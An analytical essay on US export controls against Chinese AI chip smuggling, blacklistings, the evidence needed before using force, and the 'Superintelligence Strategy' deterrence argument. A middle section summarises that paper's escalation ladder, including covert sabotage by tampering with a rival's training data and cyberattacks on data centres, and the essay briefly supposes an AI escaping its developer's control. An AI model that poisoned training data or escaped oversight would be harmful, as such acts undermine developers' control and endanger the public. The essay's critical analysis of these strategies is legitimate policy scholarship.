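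Prosecutors need much stronger evidence than officials who blacklist a company, even though blacklisting can do a company more harm than a fine, so the standard of proof does not rise steadily down the table. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, on the Entity List. That day's additions to the list were the department's first since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The department's filing, quoted in Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. Because the wording includes "becoming", a company can be listed before it has diverted anything.

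One of the other six companies was Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", saying Apex had "never diverted" restricted chips, according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. Alibaba's denial and the department's filing could both be true, because the department had alleged a risk rather than actual diversion.

Outsiders can also infer little about the evidence from the timing of a listing. Commerce officials asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. The department waited another 17 months, then acted ten days after Bessent complained on television about the delay. By then there was a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing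 calls the spying accusation groundless. Investigators may have learned something new in those months, but political pressure explains the date better.

Export controls affect all of a country's companies, so the evidence for them should concern the scale of a problem more than any one firm's conduct. The November rule on rented chips may also produce evidence that officials lacked when they wrote it. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies now have to identify their users. According to National Law Review, the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting enough computing power to Chinese customers. Congress may go further. Eastland and Diaz report that three export-control bills are on course to become part of the annual defence legislation,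 with support from OpenAI and other leading AI developers, which compete with the companies the bills would restrict.

A government can withdraw a mistaken export rule, and the companies it hurt can resume trading. Sabotage and military attacks are harder to undo because the other country may retaliate before anyone discovers the mistake.

### From smuggling to force

An argument for force could start from claims that officials already make:

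1. Chinese companies evade export controls.
2. They gain enough computing power from this to make a real difference.
3. They are close to a dangerous capability.
4. Their government would use that capability against the United States, or lose control of it.
5. Export controls and other mild measures have failed, so only force remains.

There is good evidence for the opening claim, including a guilty plea and a large gap in customs records. But a smuggler's invoices do not show how many other chips China has. The second claim would need an estimate of China's total stock of chips and some knowledge of who controls it.

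The third claim needs test results or a source inside the company, because even a perfect count of the company's chips would not show how close it was to a dangerous capability. DeepSeek said V4 was three to six months behind the best models, which puts it close to its competitors but does not show how far any of them are from, say, an AI that could disable a power grid unaided.

The fourth claim is about intentions, which neither chips nor test scores reveal. The September advisory said that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the copying, but knowing that companies are copying a chatbot is very different from planning to use AI in an attack.

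Smuggling seems to support the final claim most directly, because it shows that companies can evade export controls. But a government can close gaps in its rules, as the Commerce Department tried to do in November. The failure of export controls also does not show that force would succeed. A company can keep copies of a model's weights in several places, so an attack could destroy the data centre and leave the model intact. The attack would delay the next training run, perhaps for a long time, but the rival government would then have a strong motive to rebuild in secret.

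Suppose each of the five claims had an 80 per cent chance of being true if the ones before it were true. The chance that all five were true would be 0.8 to the power of five, or about 33 per cent. On the British scale, each claim would be "highly likely" and the conclusion "unlikely". A listener who agreed with each claim could easily miss this.

The size of the danger cannot by itself settle whether to use force, because both attacking and holding back could lead to disaster. Someone who favours force could argue that 33 per cent is enough to justify an attack when a country might be defeated or destroyed. That argument has some weight, since people insure their houses against much less likely fires. But an insurance premium is small and certain, while an attack on China could lead to a war between nuclear powers.

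### How much time do smuggled chips buy?

The second claim can be tested with some arithmetic. Assume that the computing power used to train the most advanced models grows fivefold a year. This is equivalent to about 14 per cent a month, because 1.14 multiplied by itself twelve times is roughly five. An extra 14 per cent of computing power is therefore worth about a month of ordinary progress. In general:

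months gained = 12 × ln(1 + smuggled chips ÷ other chips) ÷ ln(5)

CNAS's median estimate was that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. The stocks of one million and 300,000 in the table below are assumptions. The other two rows use Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling to the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch's central estimate was that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's computing power, which leaves about 1.3 million H100-equivalents from other sources.

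| Other chips | Smuggled chips | Increase | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 140,000 | 14% | About 1 month |
| 300,000 | 140,000 | 47% | About 3 months |
| 1.3 million | 660,000 (central estimate) | About 50% | About 3 months |
| 1.3 million | 1.6 million (top of the range) | About 120% | About 6 months |

The same 140,000 chips make three times as much difference to the smaller stock, so an official who announces only the number of smuggled chips leaves out the size of the stock they add to, which the calculation also needs. The results also depend on how fast computing power grows. If it grew only threefold a year, the first two results would rise to about six weeks and four months.

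The calculation assumes that one developer could use all the chips in China together. A company that had 20,000 chips and smuggled in another 20,000 would double its computing power and gain about five months, even though the national total would barely change. The claim that DeepSeek has Blackwells could therefore matter more than the national figures suggest. But chips that a company uses to answer customers' questions do not speed up training.

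Gaining three months would help a company that says it is three to six months behind, and that is a good reason to enforce the export rules. But smuggled chips alone would not take a company from well behind its rivals to far ahead of them.

### A threat that depends on spying

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest public case for threatening sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, which supplies training data, when the paper came out.

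"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They argue that a state that built it alone might dominate every other state or lose control of the system. Either outcome would endanger its rivals, so they would disable the project before it succeeded. Because every state can expect this, each has a reason not to try. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

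*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of escalation that starts with spying and moves to covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data so that the finished model performs badly. The paper compares this sabotage to Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. A state might then openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, strike the building with missiles, and finally turn to wider hostilities. The paper considers missile strikes probably unnecessary and denies advocating attacks, saying that it describes a situation the major powers are already in. But it also suggests that states get better at cyberattacks on AI projects, so it is partly a recommendation.

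Nuclear deterrence requires each side to know that the other could hit back, and satellites and test launches make that fairly clear. MAIM requires a state to know, before its rival's work is finished, what the rival is training, where, and how close it is to success. Hendrycks and his co-authors write that a state can expect sabotage "if *any* rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". A false belief would therefore trigger an attack just as a true one would, and the paper sets no standard of proof.

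Even a good spy agency could raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 of every 1,000 suspicious projects are close to superintelligence, and that the agency raises the alarm over 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the others. It would raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. If a government attacked after every alarm, about 70 per cent of its attacks would hit projects that were not close to superintelligence.

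As a partial answer, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that they "need not rely on espionage alone". They also suggest an AI system could examine a data centre's code on site and report only whether anyone there was building a dangerous model. This would help a great deal if it worked, but they admit it is speculative, and a state would have to trust the inspecting system.

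They are more confident about spying. They say a spy could get into most companies with only an unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging service. If that is true, governments may know far more about their rivals' AI than outsiders can. But publishing what those governments found could reveal the flaw, so the public would probably have to judge the case for sabotage without the evidence.

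*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sees some merit in mutual deterrence, since it would slow both sides down, but raises a further criticism. Better monitoring and stronger defences might one day make covert sabotage and cyberattacks impractical. States could then enforce the stand-off only by threatening missile attacks, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. MAIM looks fairly safe because it starts with sabotage and cyberattacks, but these are the steps that companies are working hardest to defend against.

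The argument also applies to the United States, which gives American officials another reason to be wary of it. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that a secretive American crash programme to build superintelligence would provoke China. Since most of the world's new AI computing power is in the United States, the first project to look threatening may well be American. An official who justified sabotaging a Chinese laboratory by saying its models were too advanced would give Beijing the same justification for sabotaging OpenAI.

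The paper also gives less support to alarm about Chinese chip smuggling than its subject might suggest. It recommends stopping smuggling mainly to keep chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states, and it counts China among the powers that deterrence can restrain.

### Reasons to hold back

The claims about chips and copying can also support restraint. A company that smuggles Nvidia chips probably can't get anything as good at home. If so, China's progress depends partly on goods that other countries can withhold, and the United States has time to try milder measures. Bessent made a similar point on 20 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying the Chinese are "probably many years behind" in building their own chips.

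But China's dependence may not last. Bessent also said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they could legally buy, because they were trying to develop their own. That suggests they are choosing to become independent, even if that may make their current models worse. Someone who favours force could even use the same dependence to argue that Washington should act while China still needs foreign chips. The evidence of dependence supports patience only if waiting would not leave the United States worse off.

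Publishing intelligence can also correct an inflated fear, as the 1961 disclosures about the missile gap partly did and the 2007 estimate on Iran did for a time. If American agencies concluded that smuggled chips had gained China only a few months, they could publish that finding and their level of confidence in it, which would make it harder for a politician to claim that China was about to overtake the United States. But, as with Iran, evidence of what a rival has done so far does not settle worries about what it could do next. An official who publishes a reassuring estimate also takes a personal risk, because colleagues will remember it if China then announces a breakthrough.

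Exposure might replace harsher action. After American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, people familiar with Moonshot and Z.AI told Reuters that development there had slowed. If closing accounts achieves that, Washington has less need to punish anyone. But an accusation can also create pressure for punishment, because a government that does nothing about a publicly known offence looks weak. When Kratsios accused Chinese entities of distillation in April, he promised that "we will be taking action", according to AFP's *China stealing US AI technology, accuses White House official*. In the Megaspeed case, a blacklisting, a congressional inquiry and new support for the export-control bills followed within weeks of the publicity.

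The most ambitious argument is that shared evidence could support an agreement. Two governments could limit some kind of AI development and check compliance through chip records, account logs or inspections. Hendrycks and his co-authors object that armed forces want the capabilities such a treaty would ban, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of cheating and carry on developing them. The present evidence is also a poor basis for an agreement because it concerns breaches of American law and American companies' terms of use. China never agreed to either, so it has little reason to help enforce them. Evidence about a danger to both countries, such as an AI system that escaped its developer's control, would be a better starting point.

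### Why DeepSeek stayed off the blacklist

In June 2026 Reuters reported that an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List in 2025, but that the Commerce Department had not published the listing (*US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, The Straits Times, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, had reportedly avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 because he feared raising tensions with Beijing. His bureau did not directly explain the delay.

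The summary of Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, places the delay "ahead of Trump's meeting" with Xi Jinping, but Reuters did not connect it to any one summit. The two leaders met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. DeepSeek was not among the seven companies that Commerce listed on 23 November.

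The DeepSeek case suggests that an alarming claim does not automatically lead to escalation. One American official said that DeepSeek was helping the Chinese armed forces, and another said without qualification that it had trained a model on banned chips. The committee evidently thought the evidence was good enough to blacklist the company, but the government declined to take that fairly mild step. An official who said today that "only force remains" against DeepSeek would have to explain why Washington had not yet tried the blacklist.

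But the case does not support any of the arguments for restraint either. The sources said officials wanted to protect relations with Beijing, which controls the supply of rare-earth minerals that American manufacturers need. They did not say officials had judged DeepSeek too dependent on foreign chips to be a threat, or that exposure had already dealt with the problem. The delay also covered more than 100 other companies, including some the committee had approved over Russian drones recovered in Poland, so it does not show how strong the evidence against DeepSeek was. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, complained that trade policy was "overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool".

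Experts quoted in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) called the delay "a positive signal", but a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman urged Washington to stop using trade and technology as weapons.

Security arguments have had more success in preventing concessions. Trump wanted to discuss letting Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China when he met Xi in South Korea in October 2025. Hindustan Times' *Trump Officials Torpedoed Nvidia’s Push to Export AI Chips to China* reports that Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, and other advisers told him the sales would threaten national security, and he dropped the subject. It was probably easier to persuade the president to leave something off the agenda than to persuade him to announce a new penalty just before a summit.

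In November, however, the administration issued its new rule on rented chips on the day Trump left for Asia. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* quotes him as telling reporters that day, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there". China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi still met Trump at the airport and the summit went ahead warmly. Restricting a whole industry's access to chips seems a larger provocation than blacklisting one company, so the fear that listing DeepSeek would wreck relations may have been exaggerated. China could still retaliate later, and the two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

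### The dialogue with China

On 25 September 2026, seventeen days after the three agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was to meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly matching descriptions from both governments, though Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments would exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about incidents.

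On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". After the summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In its own summary of the meeting, Beijing called more generally for keeping AI under human control.

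The practical arrangements were less advanced. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" the incident channel, with its scope and operation still unclear. That is weaker than the White House's statement in September that they had agreed to establish it. Its account of the summit does not mention a formal session of the dialogue. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

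The dialogue shows that public accusations need not prevent talks. It gives little support to the idea that shared evidence leads to agreement, because neither government's description of it mentions evidence about smuggling or copying, and the Chinese summary from Shenzhen does not mention chips. Trump also set a limit on what the talks could produce. He told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A treaty with inspections would probably count as such regulation, though an exchange of testing methods might not.

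Talks could still make escalation less likely by giving each government a way to ask about a suspicion before acting on it. If American agencies came to believe that a Chinese laboratory was about to build something dangerous, officials could raise it privately and judge the answer. Beijing might lie, and asking might reveal how much Washington knew. But the channel announced in September is for reporting incidents, so unless the two governments widen it, it may not cover a suspicion about a model that a company is still training.
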